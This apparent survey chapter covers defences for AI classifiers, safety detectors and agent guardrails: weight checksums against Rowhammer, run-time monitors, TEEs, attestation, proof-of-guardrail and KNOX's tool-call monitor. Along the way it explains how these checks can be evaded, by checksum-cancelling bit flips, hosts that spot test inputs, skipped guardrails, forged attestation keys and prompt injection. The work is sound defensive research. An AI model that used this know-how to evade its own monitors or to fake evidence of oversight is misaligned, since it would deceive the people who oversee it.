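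The sample is small, which limits both the positive and the negative results. The high flip rates come from one card of each of four models, and from only four of the 256 to 384 banks on each card. A card without flips may have sturdier memory, or a defence that this attack does not get around. Researchers with special test equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 after opening a row about 20,000 times, so it is not immune in principle. Data-centre cards such as the A100 can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it. Lin and colleagues warn that a triple flip would still go unnoticed on these cards, though they did not produce one on such a card.

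OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, summarises NVIDIA's updated advice from August 2026 for the people who run its machines. The advice is to switch on both ECC and the IOMMU, watch the error counts, and review who shares each card. ECC alone is not a complete defence, and a driver update can't fully fix a weakness in the memory chips. Owners of the affected cards can best protect a classifier and its detector by not running strangers' programs on the same card.

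## Checking and repairing weights while the model runs

Weights can stay in memory for days after the start-up check, and the operating system usually cannot detect changes to them. As *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) explains, Rowhammer works below the operating system and leaves no reliable trace for software to find. The device therefore has to keep checking the weights or the results it computes from them.

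The obvious way to check the weights is to hash them again. *BridgeHammer* (2026) describes an attack on a processor whose graphics unit shares the main memory. The attack flips bits in the weights after the program has loaded them and before it processes the first picture. The paper shows that a SHA-256 hash computed just before that picture detects the change. The hash took 2.42 ms for a model of 262 KiB and 206 ms for one of 24.3 MiB. At those speeds, hashing the 4.3 MB of the running example would take between 32 and 39 ms. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 ms for each one, so a processor that hashed the weights before every picture could do little else.

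Larger models take longer to check. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimate in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that a CPU can need several minutes to hash 100 GB. They propose hashing on the GPU, but even a GPU that reads 3 TB per second needs 33 ms just to read 100 GB.

A designer who can't hash all the weights for every input has to choose which to check, how often, where to store the correct values, and what the device does after a mismatch. *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) saves time by hashing only the layers most vulnerable to bit flips. An attacker who knows which layers those are can target the others, although this will probably take more flips.

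### Checksums over groups of weights

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, replaced the hash with a sum that takes much less computation. They first studied which bits the standard gradient search picks in models with one-byte weights. In 1,000 flips per classifier, the search chose the top bit every time in ResNet-20 and 913 times in ResNet-18. Flipping that bit changes a weight by 128, which is easy to detect in a sum.

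The method divides each layer into groups of weights, adds up each group to get M, and keeps two bits of the result as a signature:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2, S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. The developer computes the signatures from the clean model, and the chip stores them in on-chip memory, where Rowhammer does not work. Each time the chip fetches weights from DRAM, it recomputes the signatures and compares them with the stored ones.

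Take a group of eight weights: 5, −12, 30, 7, −3, 18, −20 and 9.

| Change to the group | M | Signature (S_A, S_B) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 0, 0 | |
| Top bit of 5 (becomes −123) | −94 | 1, 1 | Detected |
| Top bits of 5 and −12 (become −123 and 116) | 34 | 0, 0 | Missed |
| Second-highest bit of 5 (becomes 69) | 98 | 0, 0 | Missed |

The pair of flips goes undetected because one lowers the sum by 128 and the other raises it by 128. One way RADAR makes such pairs harder to arrange is interleaving, which builds each group from weights that are far apart in the layer. If the spacing is secret, an attacker does not know which weights share a group, and flips in different groups cannot cancel.

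The other is a secret mask that marks which weights the chip reverses in sign before adding them. Suppose it reverses −12, −3, −20 and 9. The clean sum is then 86, with signature 0, 0. After the same pair of flips, both changes lower the sum, which becomes −170 with signature 1, 0, so the chip detects them. With a random mask, an attacker who knows the groups still has a 50% chance of getting any one pair past the check. The attacker's chance may be higher in large groups, because the mask is only 16 bits long. If the chip repeats the mask along a group of 512, as the published algorithm seems to imply, two weights 16 places apart are either both reversed or both left unchanged, so opposite flips in them always cancel.

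Flips in the second-highest bit often go undetected too, but an attacker needs about 30 of them to damage ResNet-20 as much as 10 top-bit flips would. A third signature bit detects them but requires more storage.

On ResNet-18 with groups of 512 weights, RADAR detected about 96% of the chosen bit flips. Its signatures used 5.6 KB, and the check increased running time by 1.83% in a simulation. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard error-detecting code, used 36.4 KB and increased running time by 9.7%. For the running example, RADAR's signatures would use about 2.1 KB.

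As published, the sums cover only the one-byte weights. The CoarseHammer attack described earlier mainly flips bits in classifiers' 32-bit biases, so the sums would not detect it. The designer would have to extend the check to the biases or keep them on the chip.

### Zeroing, reloading and correcting weights

When a group's signature does not match, RADAR sets every weight in the group to zero. Most weights are small, so zero is usually closer to the right value than a weight with a flipped top bit. Flipping ten bits reduced ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy from 69.79% to 0.18%. Zeroing restored it to 60.69% with groups of 512 weights and to 66.33% with groups of 128. The paper's abstract gives a figure of "above 69%", which its results do not support. Zeroing fewer weights does less harm, and according to *BitFlipScope* (2025), a scheme that zeroes only the affected weight kept a vision transformer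 above 85% accuracy with one flipped bit in 50,000.

An attacker can also exploit zeroing. The last matrix of the classifier in the running example has 640 weights, which form two groups of up to 512. One detected flip in each group would make the chip zero the whole matrix, and the classifier would then give every picture the same class. In a detector, the same attack could make the score constant, perhaps below the threshold. Even a milder repair shifts a detector's scores, so the threshold the developer set for the intact model no longer gives the intended false-alarm rate.

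Reloading a clean copy avoids these problems. If the developer signed a list with one hash for each 4 KB block of weights, the device can fetch only the damaged block from flash and verify it, which takes about 0.04 ms at 100 MB per second. The device should put the new copy in a different part of the DRAM, because the old location probably contains a weak cell that the attacker can flip again.

A device without local storage may have to reload the model over a network. For this case, *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) keeps redundant data that amounts to 1.9% to 5% of a language model's memory. The software finds the damaged layer, narrows the fault down to rows and columns of the matrix, and solves linear equations to recover the exact original values. It can recover up to 50 weights per layer, more than 100 times as fast as reloading the whole model. The redundant data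 is too large for on-chip memory in most devices, so it needs its own protection.

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) computes error-correcting bits for the top bits of the most sensitive layers and uses a secret key to hide them in the lowest bits of less sensitive layers, so it needs no extra memory. After 500 chosen bit flips reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.1%, the correction restored it to 94.9%. A circuit that checks the weights as they load added 0.41% to the area of a small accelerator and caused no delay. In the main tests, however, errors hit only the protected layers and leave the hidden bits intact. An attacker who can flip bits anywhere in the DRAM could also corrupt the other layers, including the hidden bits.

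### BARE-AI's performance counters

Damaged weights change what each layer produces, so a monitor can look for the damage there. Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, from the group behind the SAMURAI counters, describe such a monitor in October 2026. For every layer, its counters record:

- the average, spread and total energy of the outputs, and the share that is close to zero
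- the shape of their distribution (entropy, skewness and kurtosis)
- how far they have drifted from a stored clean profile, both directly and in their frequency spectrum
- the number of operations and the throughput

A small model trained on clean and damaged networks reads these values and decides whether the weights are intact. If they aren't, the system compares each layer with its clean profile to find the damaged layers. It then computes z = (w − μ)/σ for each weight w in those layers, where μ and σ are the layer's original average and standard deviation. If z is too far from zero, the system resets the weight to μ.

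| Model | Detection accuracy | Accuracy before | After the attack | After repair | Bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.7% | 71.1% | 3.9% | 69.8% | 20 |
| AlexNet | 98.3% | 83.4% | 11.2% | 81.7% | 10 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.1% | 75.3% | 5.2% | 72.5% | 20 |
| ResNet-18 | 97.8% | 69.8% | 0.1% | 67.4% | 15 |
| ViT-B | 93% | 85% | 25% | 81% | 20 |
| MobileNetV2 | 91% | 78% | 20% | 74% | 20 |
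| Qwen3-0.6B | 84% | 67.8% | 15% | 28% | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 67.3% | 22% | 27% | 100 |
| BERT-Large | 74% | 91% | 1.25% | 9% | 200 |

The repair works well on the six image classifiers and poorly on the three language models, where errors accumulate through many layers. It also depends on the kind of flip. The z-test easily finds the huge weights that flipped exponent bits produce. When an attack instead reversed the signs of 100 large weights, ResNet-18 fell from 93.1% to 29.3% on CIFAR-10, and the repair brought it back only to 46.9%. The reason is probably that the average weight is close to zero, so a weight and its negative are about equally far from it. A test that removes the damaged weight also removes healthy ones of the same size. (Another table in *BARE-AI* lists a recovery of 94.1% for what appears to be the same attack, which is higher than the intact model's accuracy.)

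The detection rate was 95% to 98% for exponent flips but 70% to 75% for flips in the fraction, which do much less damage. It was at least 93.8% for attacks designed to keep the counters normal. In the experiments with one to eight random flips, 2.9% to 4.2% of tests on intact models raised a false alarm. If that rate applied to each picture, a camera taking 30 pictures a second would raise more than 50 false alarms a minute, and any of them could start a repair that removes healthy weights.

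The monitor added 3.4% to 3.9% to the chip's area, 2.4% to 2.6% to its energy use and 9.3% to 11.9% to its running time. With only 20 counters, the added running time fell to 6.3% and the detection rate was 93.6%. Rahaman and colleagues designed the monitor's circuits in detail for a 28-nanometre process but estimated the accelerator's size and energy by scaling published measurements of Eyeriss, an older research chip. The percentages are therefore estimates and were not measured on a chip with the monitor built in.

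A more serious limitation is that the detection figures come from three large models combined in software on a GPU, whereas the overheads are for a tiny three-layer network that would replace them on the chip. The paper does not report the tiny network's accuracy separately. One of the most useful inputs to the software version was the classifier's loss, which normally requires the correct answer, and a deployed camera does not have that. The team also did not test how the monitor reacts when the pictures change, for example at night. Since SAMURAI uses similar counters to find adversarial inputs, unusual pictures could easily trigger false reports of damaged weights.

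### Checksums over matrix products

Intact weights can still give a wrong answer if a multiply-accumulate unit makes an error or a value changes in a cache. A checksum over the matrix product can detect this. Suppose a layer multiplies the input x = (5, 2) by a matrix W with the rows (2, −1) and (3, 4). The outputs are 8 and 23, which add up to 31. The columns of W add up to 5 and 3, and 5 × 5 + 3 × 2 is also 31. If the chip computes 24 instead of 23, the two totals differ. The check needs about as many multiplications as one extra row in the matrix, or 0.1% more for a layer with 1,000 outputs.

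If the column sums come from the clean model and stay on the chip, the check also detects most changes to the weights. Like a plain sum over a group, it misses two changes in one column that cancel out. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes a version that instead adds up a batch of inputs and multiplies the total by W. This version detects arithmetic errors but not corrupted weights, because both sides of the comparison use the same corrupted matrix.

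With integers the totals match exactly, but floating-point arithmetic rounds, so the chip has to tolerate small differences. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) examines the false alarms that rounding causes in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. *ReaLM* (2025) adjusts the check to the size and frequency of errors, since networks tolerate many small errors and recomputing after each one would waste time. Checksums also add memory accesses, which already limit the speed of language models. *Not All Errors Are Equal* therefore protects only selected computations, which avoids most of the loss of accuracy with a fraction of the overhead of protecting them all. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) tests a simpler check based on the lengths of vectors, but still recommends checksums for some computations.

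### Test inputs with known answers

A device can also run a fixed input through the model at intervals and compare the output with a stored copy. This tests the weights, the biases, the arithmetic and the program at once. For instance, it would reveal the altered library code in the GPUBreach attack, which a checksum of the weights would miss.

Tahmasivand and colleagues do this for language models. After the model generates each reply, and before the user sees it, the model processes a fixed text, and the software compares the final layer's output with a reference of less than 1 KB. They ran 500,000 tests on each of ten models, flipping one random bit each time. A fixed text of 200 tokens (short pieces of text) revealed 91.1% to 99.8% of the flips and added 1% to 7.7% to the running time. A text of 1,000 tokens revealed 96.8% to 99.9% and added 3.5% to 28.9%. Most of the missed flips were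 in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on the model's predictions. Because the outputs must match exactly, the reference has to come from a chip that rounds numbers the same way.

The natural way to test a detector is to run it on two stored pictures, one ordinary and one adversarial. If it does not flag the adversarial picture, something is wrong. An attacker may have changed its weights, raised its threshold or disconnected its alarm. If both pictures score far from the threshold, the test would miss a small change to the threshold, so the designer should add pictures that score just above and just below it.

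Well-chosen inputs can reveal smaller changes. *VerIDeep* (2018) searches for inputs whose outputs change as much as possible when the weights change, so that a customer can check a model running on someone else's server. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) shows that this sensitivity makes the inputs recognisable. A dishonest host that knew which of five methods the customer used could identify, on average, at least 96% of the test inputs. It could then answer those from a clean copy of the model and everything else from the altered one. An attacker could do this by controlling the program that feeds the accelerator, but not by flipping bits alone. The test therefore has to enter before any software that the attacker might control.

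### Cheap checks and authentication tags

The table compares the methods for the 4.3 MB of weights in the running example. The times come from different models and machines, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Method | Reference data | Extra time | When it reveals a change | What an informed attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group sums (RADAR) | 2.1 KB | 1.8% | Before the chip uses the weights | Flips that cancel, or flips in lower bits |
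| Cyclic redundancy check | 13.7 KB | 9.7% | Before the chip uses the weights | Flips that cancel; there is no secret |
| 8-byte tags on 512-byte blocks (MGX) | 67.5 KB | 2.9–4.3%, with encryption | Before the chip uses the weights | The key, or a guess that succeeds once in 18 billion billion tries |
| SHA-256 of all weights | 32 bytes | 32–39 ms per check | At the next check | Good timing |
| Test input (LM-Fix) | Under 1 KB | 1–7.7% | Before the reply, or at the next test | A change that does not affect the test |

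A RADAR signature has two bits, so an arbitrary change to a group has roughly a one-in-four chance of leaving the signature unchanged. The sums work because they target the flips that the standard search usually selects, but an attacker can choose others. Lee and colleagues point out that non-cryptographic defences often test well but have no theoretical guarantee. Tags provide that guarantee and take only slightly longer, so a new chip should use them. The group sums are more useful for existing devices, where software can add them without new circuits on the path to memory.

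Checking weights at intervals gives an attack time to work before it is detected. With a check every 30 seconds, a camera could process 900 pictures while its detector is disabled. Tahmasivand and colleagues defend longer intervals because GPUHammer took a long time to find a useful bit flip, but GPUThor is far faster. An attacker who can write to memory freely could also restore the correct values just before each check, though checking at random times makes this harder.

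Tags do not detect arithmetic errors or altered programs, so it is sensible to check the tag on every block read from memory and also run a test input every few seconds.

### When a check fails

An attacker who can't get past a check may try to disable it. If the comparison runs in ordinary software, changing one branch is enough to make every check succeed. The BARE-AI design keeps its monitor's counters and settings in a few kilobytes of on-chip memory. The monitor is small enough that the designer could build the decision circuit three times and take a majority vote, using less than 4% of the area of even the smallest accelerator in the study.

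As at start-up, the device should never run the classifier without its detector. It should fail closed, by blocking the classifier's answer whenever it cannot confirm that the detector is intact. The safest arrangement is to hold back every answer until a completed check releases it, because a system that blocks answers only when it receives an alarm fails as soon as someone cuts the connection.

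Failing closed, or stopping when a check fails, makes denial of service easy. Intel designed the original SGX to stop the entire machine when it found altered data in protected memory. *SoK* (2022), a survey of Rowhammer attacks, describes how an attacker could create their own protected area and flip a single bit in it, which would stop every other program on the machine too.

Designers can limit the damage by responding in steps. The device first blocks the affected answer, reloads the damaged weights into another part of memory and processes the image again. If the fault returns, the device alerts the owner and switches to a fallback that does not depend on the classifier. For a driving system, giving no answer is not a safe fallback. The attacker can trigger the fallback at will, so it must not give the attacker what they want. For example, if a gate stays shut and calls a guard when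 its camera fails, sabotaging the camera only delays people instead of letting the attacker in.

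## Trusted execution environments and attestation

Most of the run-time checks described so far depend on ordinary software, so an attacker who controls the operating system can switch them off. A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a program's memory even from such an attacker, although the operating system can still start, pause or stop the program. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes this as a separation of roles in which a cloud provider runs the chip, a processor maker secures it, and the customer controls the data.

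Arm's TrustZone, common in phones and available in many microcontrollers, divides a device into a normal world, which runs the main operating system, and a secure world with a small system of its own. Every memory access carries an extra bit that identifies the world it comes from, and circuits on the chip block normal-world accesses to secure memory. The designer can also give the secure world sole control of a peripheral, such as the camera. TrustZone protects against malware, but it does not itself encrypt external memory, so it does not stop someone from reading that memory with a physical probe.

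Server TEEs usually protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, from the hypervisor, the program that runs several virtual machines on one server. Intel's TDX encrypts each protected machine's memory under a separate key and places a small program signed by Intel between the machine and the hypervisor. In AMD's SEV-SNP, a separate security processor manages the keys, and a table records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The main processor checks this table, so the hypervisor cannot write to a protected page or replace it with another without being detected.

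NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protected area to a GPU. The GPU blocks the host from accessing the GPU's memory and exchanges only encrypted data with the protected virtual machine. The H100, a data-centre GPU, does not encrypt the memory inside its package, because NVIDIA relies on the package to keep probes out.

### Overhead on recent GPUs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests of language models with and without protection on a server with TDX and eight B200 GPUs, the generation after the H100. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells protected inference. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests of two language models on one H100 in Google's cloud.

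| Setup | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One B200, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Four B200s, tuned software | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, tuned software | About 3% |
| One B200, standard software | 34–39% |
| One H100 (Wang and colleagues) | 15–17% |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

The GPU does its arithmetic at almost full speed in either mode, and nearly all the extra time comes from communication. Each time the CPU gives the GPU a piece of work, the command crosses an encrypted channel, which takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. One language model needed about 185 commands for each step of its output, which added 2.3 ms per step. Software can avoid most of this by recording a long series of commands and submitting them as one. In a test program, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. (Asad and Grunseid estimate the overhead as 12 microseconds per command. For the slow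 version of that program, this predicts 2.2 ms per step, but they measured 3.7 ms, so the estimate is a minimum.)

The losses of 34% to 39% have a different cause. Language-model software normally copies one piece of text back to the CPU while the GPU computes the next, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy. A software update that moves the copying to a separate worker removes nearly all the delay.

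When a model runs on several GPUs, the links between them also need encryption, which reduces their bandwidth by 10% to 18%. On eight GPUs, a model given 1,024 input tokens lost 14.4% of its throughput when it generated 256 tokens, but only about 1% when it generated 2,048. A safety classifier that reads a long prompt and returns a one-word verdict has a throughput loss at the high end of this range if it is large enough to need several GPUs.

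A small image classifier has no such links to encrypt. If the software submitted ResNet-110's 110 layers one at a time, the commands would add about 1.3 ms per picture, a small delay for a camera that takes a picture every 33 ms.

Asad and Grunseid also report that protection does not increase energy use, but this is true only with the tuned software. With the standard software at the heaviest load, protection reduced the GPU's power draw by 21% and its token output by 39%, so each token took about 29% more energy.

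Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, measured against the slower, protected machine. Measured against the unprotected machine, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. Time to first token rose by 21.8% and 27.8%. They did not trace the cause or try tuned software, so their results may differ from those for the B200 as much because of software as because of the GPU. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity for a similar machine.

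### Splitting a model

On a server with a confidential GPU, the simplest choice is to put the whole system inside the TEE. On a phone or camera, the secure world often has little memory and no access to the accelerator, so researchers have looked for ways to run only part of a model there.

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) keeps control of the calculation inside the TEE but sends the large matrix products to an ordinary GPU and checks the results. The check resembles the checksum over matrix products described earlier, but it uses secret random multipliers so that an attacker cannot choose errors that cancel. In the same example, the input (5, 2) and the matrix rows (2, −1) and (3, 4) give the outputs 8 and 23. If the secret multipliers are 7 and 3, the outputs combine to 7 × 8 + 3 × 23 = 125. The TEE has already combined the matrix rows with the same multipliers to get (23, 5), and multiplying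 that by the input gives 23 × 5 + 5 × 2, which is also 125.

To hide the input x, the TEE adds a random mask m before sending it to the GPU. The GPU returns W(x + m) = Wx + Wm, where W is the layer's weight matrix, and the TEE subtracts Wm, which it computed in advance. Each mask is safe to use only once. Compared with running everything in an Intel SGX enclave, Slalom was 6 to 20 times as fast when it only checked the GPU's results and 4 to 11 times as fast when it also hid the inputs. However, Slalom does not keep the model secret from the GPU, which holds the weights unencrypted.

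*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) runs a classifier's last layers in TrustZone and the rest in the normal world. Hiding a single layer added about 3% overhead and was enough to stop attacks that determine whether a particular picture was in the training data. Those attacks rely heavily on the last layers, so the result is only weak evidence that the same defence would stop an attacker from copying the model or crafting adversarial examples.

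Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2024) later tested several ways of splitting a model in *No Privacy Left Outside* and found them all less safe than people had believed, because the exposed layers reveal a lot. Companies often build a classifier by further training a public one. An attacker can take the exposed layers, fill in the hidden ones from the public model, and train this hybrid on the real system's answers. The best place to split also varied between models and image datasets, so a designer could not choose a safe split in advance.

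In TEESlice, the developer decides on the split before training. The public model runs unchanged outside the TEE, and the developer trains small private additions that run only inside it. This protected the private weights as well as putting the whole model in the TEE would, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier splits. However, an attacker can study the public part at leisure, which is a drawback for a system that must resist adversarial examples.

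Some designs for language models scramble the exposed weights instead. *Game of Arrows* (2025) describes how an attacker can undo the scrambling by comparing the directions of the scrambled weight rows with those of the public model's rows. On servers, confidential GPUs add little overhead, so there is little reason to accept such risks.

### Protecting the input and the verdict

A designer short of secure memory might put only the detector in the TEE. As with a detector in a secure element, malware could still send the detector a harmless image and the classifier an adversarial one. If a program outside the TEE acts on the detector's output, malware can also change that program to ignore alarms.

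| Inside the TEE | What malware in the operating system can still do |
|---|---|
| Detector | Ignore the verdict, or show the detector a different picture |
| Detector and final decision | Show the detector a different picture, or send it a false answer from the classifier |
| Selected layers | Replace the values that pass between the layers |
| Everything from the camera to the output signal | Stop the system |

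The TEE can protect the detector's verdict by holding a key that the rest of the system needs. Suppose a gate opens only when it receives a command containing a number the gate has just chosen and a valid authentication tag. The TEE uses the key to compute the tag only after the detector has accepted the picture. Malware can keep the gate shut, but it cannot open the gate or reuse an old command.

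The input needs an equally direct route. On a TrustZone device, the designer can assign the camera interface to the secure world, which then passes the same picture to both models. On a server, the customer can encrypt the picture so that only the TEE can decrypt it. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a system for a similar problem, in which someone removes part of a grant application before a language model scores it. The system records hashes of the original file and the cleaned-up text, and signs them together with the score. An auditor can then check that the model received the whole application.

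How much must run inside the TEE depends on the detector. Yun and colleagues' detector reads the classifier's internal values, so the classifier has to run in the TEE too. Otherwise, malware could send the detector values recorded from an ordinary picture. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector needs only the picture and the predicted class, so it could run in the TEE without the classifier, provided that the TEE also issues the final command for that same class.

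### Attestation and release of the key

A company that sends its weights to someone else's server needs evidence that a TEE will receive them. Attestation provides this evidence, and a service called a key broker uses it to decide whether to release the key that decrypts the weights. The exchange has five steps.

1. **Measurement.** As the protected machine starts, the processor hashes each piece of software it loads and adds the result to a running value: M_new = H(M_old, H(component)). Changing, removing or reordering any component changes the final value.
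2. **Challenge.** The broker sends a random number that it will never use again, so an attacker cannot answer with an old report.
3. **Signed report.** The TEE creates a new pair of transport keys. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and the public transport key. A confidential GPU signs a report of its own.
4. **Verification.** The broker checks that the signatures lead back to the chip makers, that the measurement matches an approved version, and that the random number is the one it sent.
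5. **Release.** The broker encrypts the weights' key with the public transport key. Only the TEE that holds the matching private key can open it.

The broker can also keep old software from getting the key. When the developer replaces a weak detector, it removes the old measurement from the approved list. But a machine that already has the key can keep using it unless its software has to request the key again at intervals.

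The attestation report covers only what the machine loaded at launch. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system where one protected machine runs many customers' programs. Two different programs on the same machine had identical reports, so either could have fetched a key meant for the other, and the company had to add a separate identity for each program. Similarly, if the measured software loads a detector's weights from a file without checking them, the report will be the same for a good detector and a useless one. The measured software should therefore accept only a package the developer signed, or include the package's hash in the report. Even then, the report won't show bits that flip after launch.

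In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI systems inside TEEs, published a standard for this exchange, the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the manifest lets a model's builder set the conditions under which a customer's machine can decrypt the weights, and withdraw access if those conditions change. One of OPAQUE's executives said that the standard "protects the model from the customer".

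The public demonstration tests much less than this, because it runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary process, with made-up attestation reports and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 conformance tests also use made-up certificates, and they skip the cryptographic check of the GPU's report. Passing them shows that the software follows the standard, but not that any hardware does. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Pogorelec points out that the broker also cannot distinguish a genuine signature from one made with a key that someone has extracted from a chip.

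### Proof that a detector ran

Attestation can also give the user evidence about a particular answer. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who says that a guardrail checks every reply from an AI agent but secretly skips the check. A guardrail is a kind of detector, a rule or model that blocks unsafe replies or actions. An agent is a language model that uses other programs, called tools, to carry out tasks.

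In this system, the guardrail's code is public and the developer's agent stays secret. A TEE first measures a program that contains the guardrail, then loads the agent into it. For each request x and reply r, the program puts Hash(x, r) in the attestation report. The user checks the report's signature, compares the measurement with that of the public code, and recomputes the hash. In tests, this check detected all 10 altered guardrails, all 100 altered reports and all 100 altered replies.

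Jin and colleagues ran the system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, in which the cloud provider's own hypervisor isolates the program. The guardrail and the agent took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE. The headline average slowdown of 34% matches the two content-safety measurements, but the average of all four measurements is 30%. Producing a report took another 98 ms, and checking it took 5 ms. The rented machine cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of 1.04 cents, mainly because the enclave needs enough memory for a full operating system.

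These times do not show how fast a guardrail model runs inside a TEE, because Llama Guard 3, the safety classifier in the test, ran on an outside service. The attestation report proves that the measured program sent the text to that service, but not which weights the service used. Jin and colleagues leave it to users to decide whether to trust such services.

They also warn that proving a guardrail ran does not prove that the agent is safe. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe texts in their test, and 41% of the texts it flagged were safe. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can practise getting bad replies past it. The developer's private agent could also bypass the guardrail if it can run commands in the enclave, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only text prompts.

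### KNOX and the record of an agent's actions

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, October 2026) applies the same idea to actions. The system lets regulators test an agent without seeing its weights, and runs on a server with TDX and an H100. The dangers it addresses include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read.

Before the agent reads any outside material, a planning model turns the user's request into a list of expected tool calls. A monitor then blocks each call the agent proposes unless its tool, settings and position match the next call on the list. A second language model assesses whether sending personal data would break privacy law. The operating system blocks any system calls that the listed tools do not need.

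The monitor records each decision in a chain:

c_i = H(c_(i−1), i, m_i)

Here m_i is the hash of record i, and c_i is the value of the chain after that record. Removing, changing or moving a record changes the last value. The hardware signs one report containing that value and a hash of the record's overall structure, so any number of regulators can check the whole run later. They can also compare the hashes of the models' weights with those the developer declared.

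Duddu and colleagues tested three agent models on 400 short scenarios. The monitor blocked every unplanned tool call it observed and allowed every planned one, as an exact comparison should. The exact comparison also prevents an agent from responding to new information with a useful but unplanned step. The monitor alone stopped 74% of forbidden system calls, because some came from inside a tool, where it could not observe them. Adding the operating system's restrictions stopped them all.

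The judge, which most closely resembles the detectors discussed earlier, blocked all the unlawful disclosures by two of the agent models but only 81.8% of those by the third. It also wrongly blocked between 4% and 10% of lawful disclosures.

KNOX added less than 1% to the running time. A hardware report took about 4 ms, and each further signature took about 0.1 ms. The measured overheads exclude the time the judge takes to run and the slowdown from running the models in a TEE. Duddu and colleagues cite benchmarks with a TEE slowdown below 7%, but Wang and colleagues later measured a much larger slowdown on the same type of GPU.

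Duddu and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy but say they cannot prove it, and that a malicious judge could undermine the system. The hardware report also does not directly show that the operating system installed the restrictions for each request, a gap they leave for future work. More generally, Bicakci states that attestation can show that the approved model processed the unmodified input, but not that the model made a good decision.

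### Attacks on the memory bus

Proof-of-Guardrail and KNOX depend on signatures that only genuine hardware can produce. In 2025, three studies showed that someone with physical access to an Intel or AMD server could get around this safeguard by placing an interposer, a small circuit board that can observe or alter signals, between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment | What the attacker gained |
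|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Ability to read, change and replay SGX memory, and to corrupt or replay SEV-SNP memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX, and a signing key from an SEV-SNP machine |

The cost of equipment used to be a serious obstacle to such attacks. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues observed an enclave's memory accesses in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, using a setup that later researchers estimated cost about $170,000. The builders of WireTap used second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

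WireTap only reads traffic on the bus. These processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value, so an attacker who knows some of the data can build a dictionary of encrypted values and recognise them when they reappear. The researchers used this to extract attestation keys. They say anyone with such a key can pass off an unprotected machine as genuine SGX hardware (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

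The Battering RAM attack uses an interposer that behaves normally while the machine starts, so it passes the start-up checks. The interposer then silently redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls, as The Hacker News (2025) reports. This lets the attacker restore old encrypted data, which the processor accepts because it keeps no version numbers. Researchers at KU Leuven built the interposer with colleagues in Birmingham, and the university says it costs less than 50 euros.

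*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the first method to newer servers, using an interposer that a hobbyist could build with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, because the equipment can monitor only one of the server's memory channels and the chosen data has to pass through it. The team recovered the private key after observing Intel's own attestation software make a single signature, on a machine that was fully up to date and had passed all of Intel's checks.

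With that key, the attacker can sign any report for any computer. Chuang and colleagues ran GPU programs without protection while presenting valid evidence, taken from a different machine, of NVIDIA's confidential mode. An attacker could use the same method to obtain weights from a key broker, or to make it appear that a detector checked a reply when no detector was running. This applies directly to KNOX because its reports rely on TDX. Nobody has shown these attacks on Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon controls the hardware.

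These server processors lack the hash tree needed to detect replay, although Asad and Grunseid list replay among the changes that a TEE's hardware detects. Some attacks also work without physical access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, lists attacks that use malicious interrupts from the hypervisor.

### Who has to guard the machine

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that physical attacks like these are outside SEV-SNP's scope and that AMD plans no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also puts them out of scope, though it lists 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

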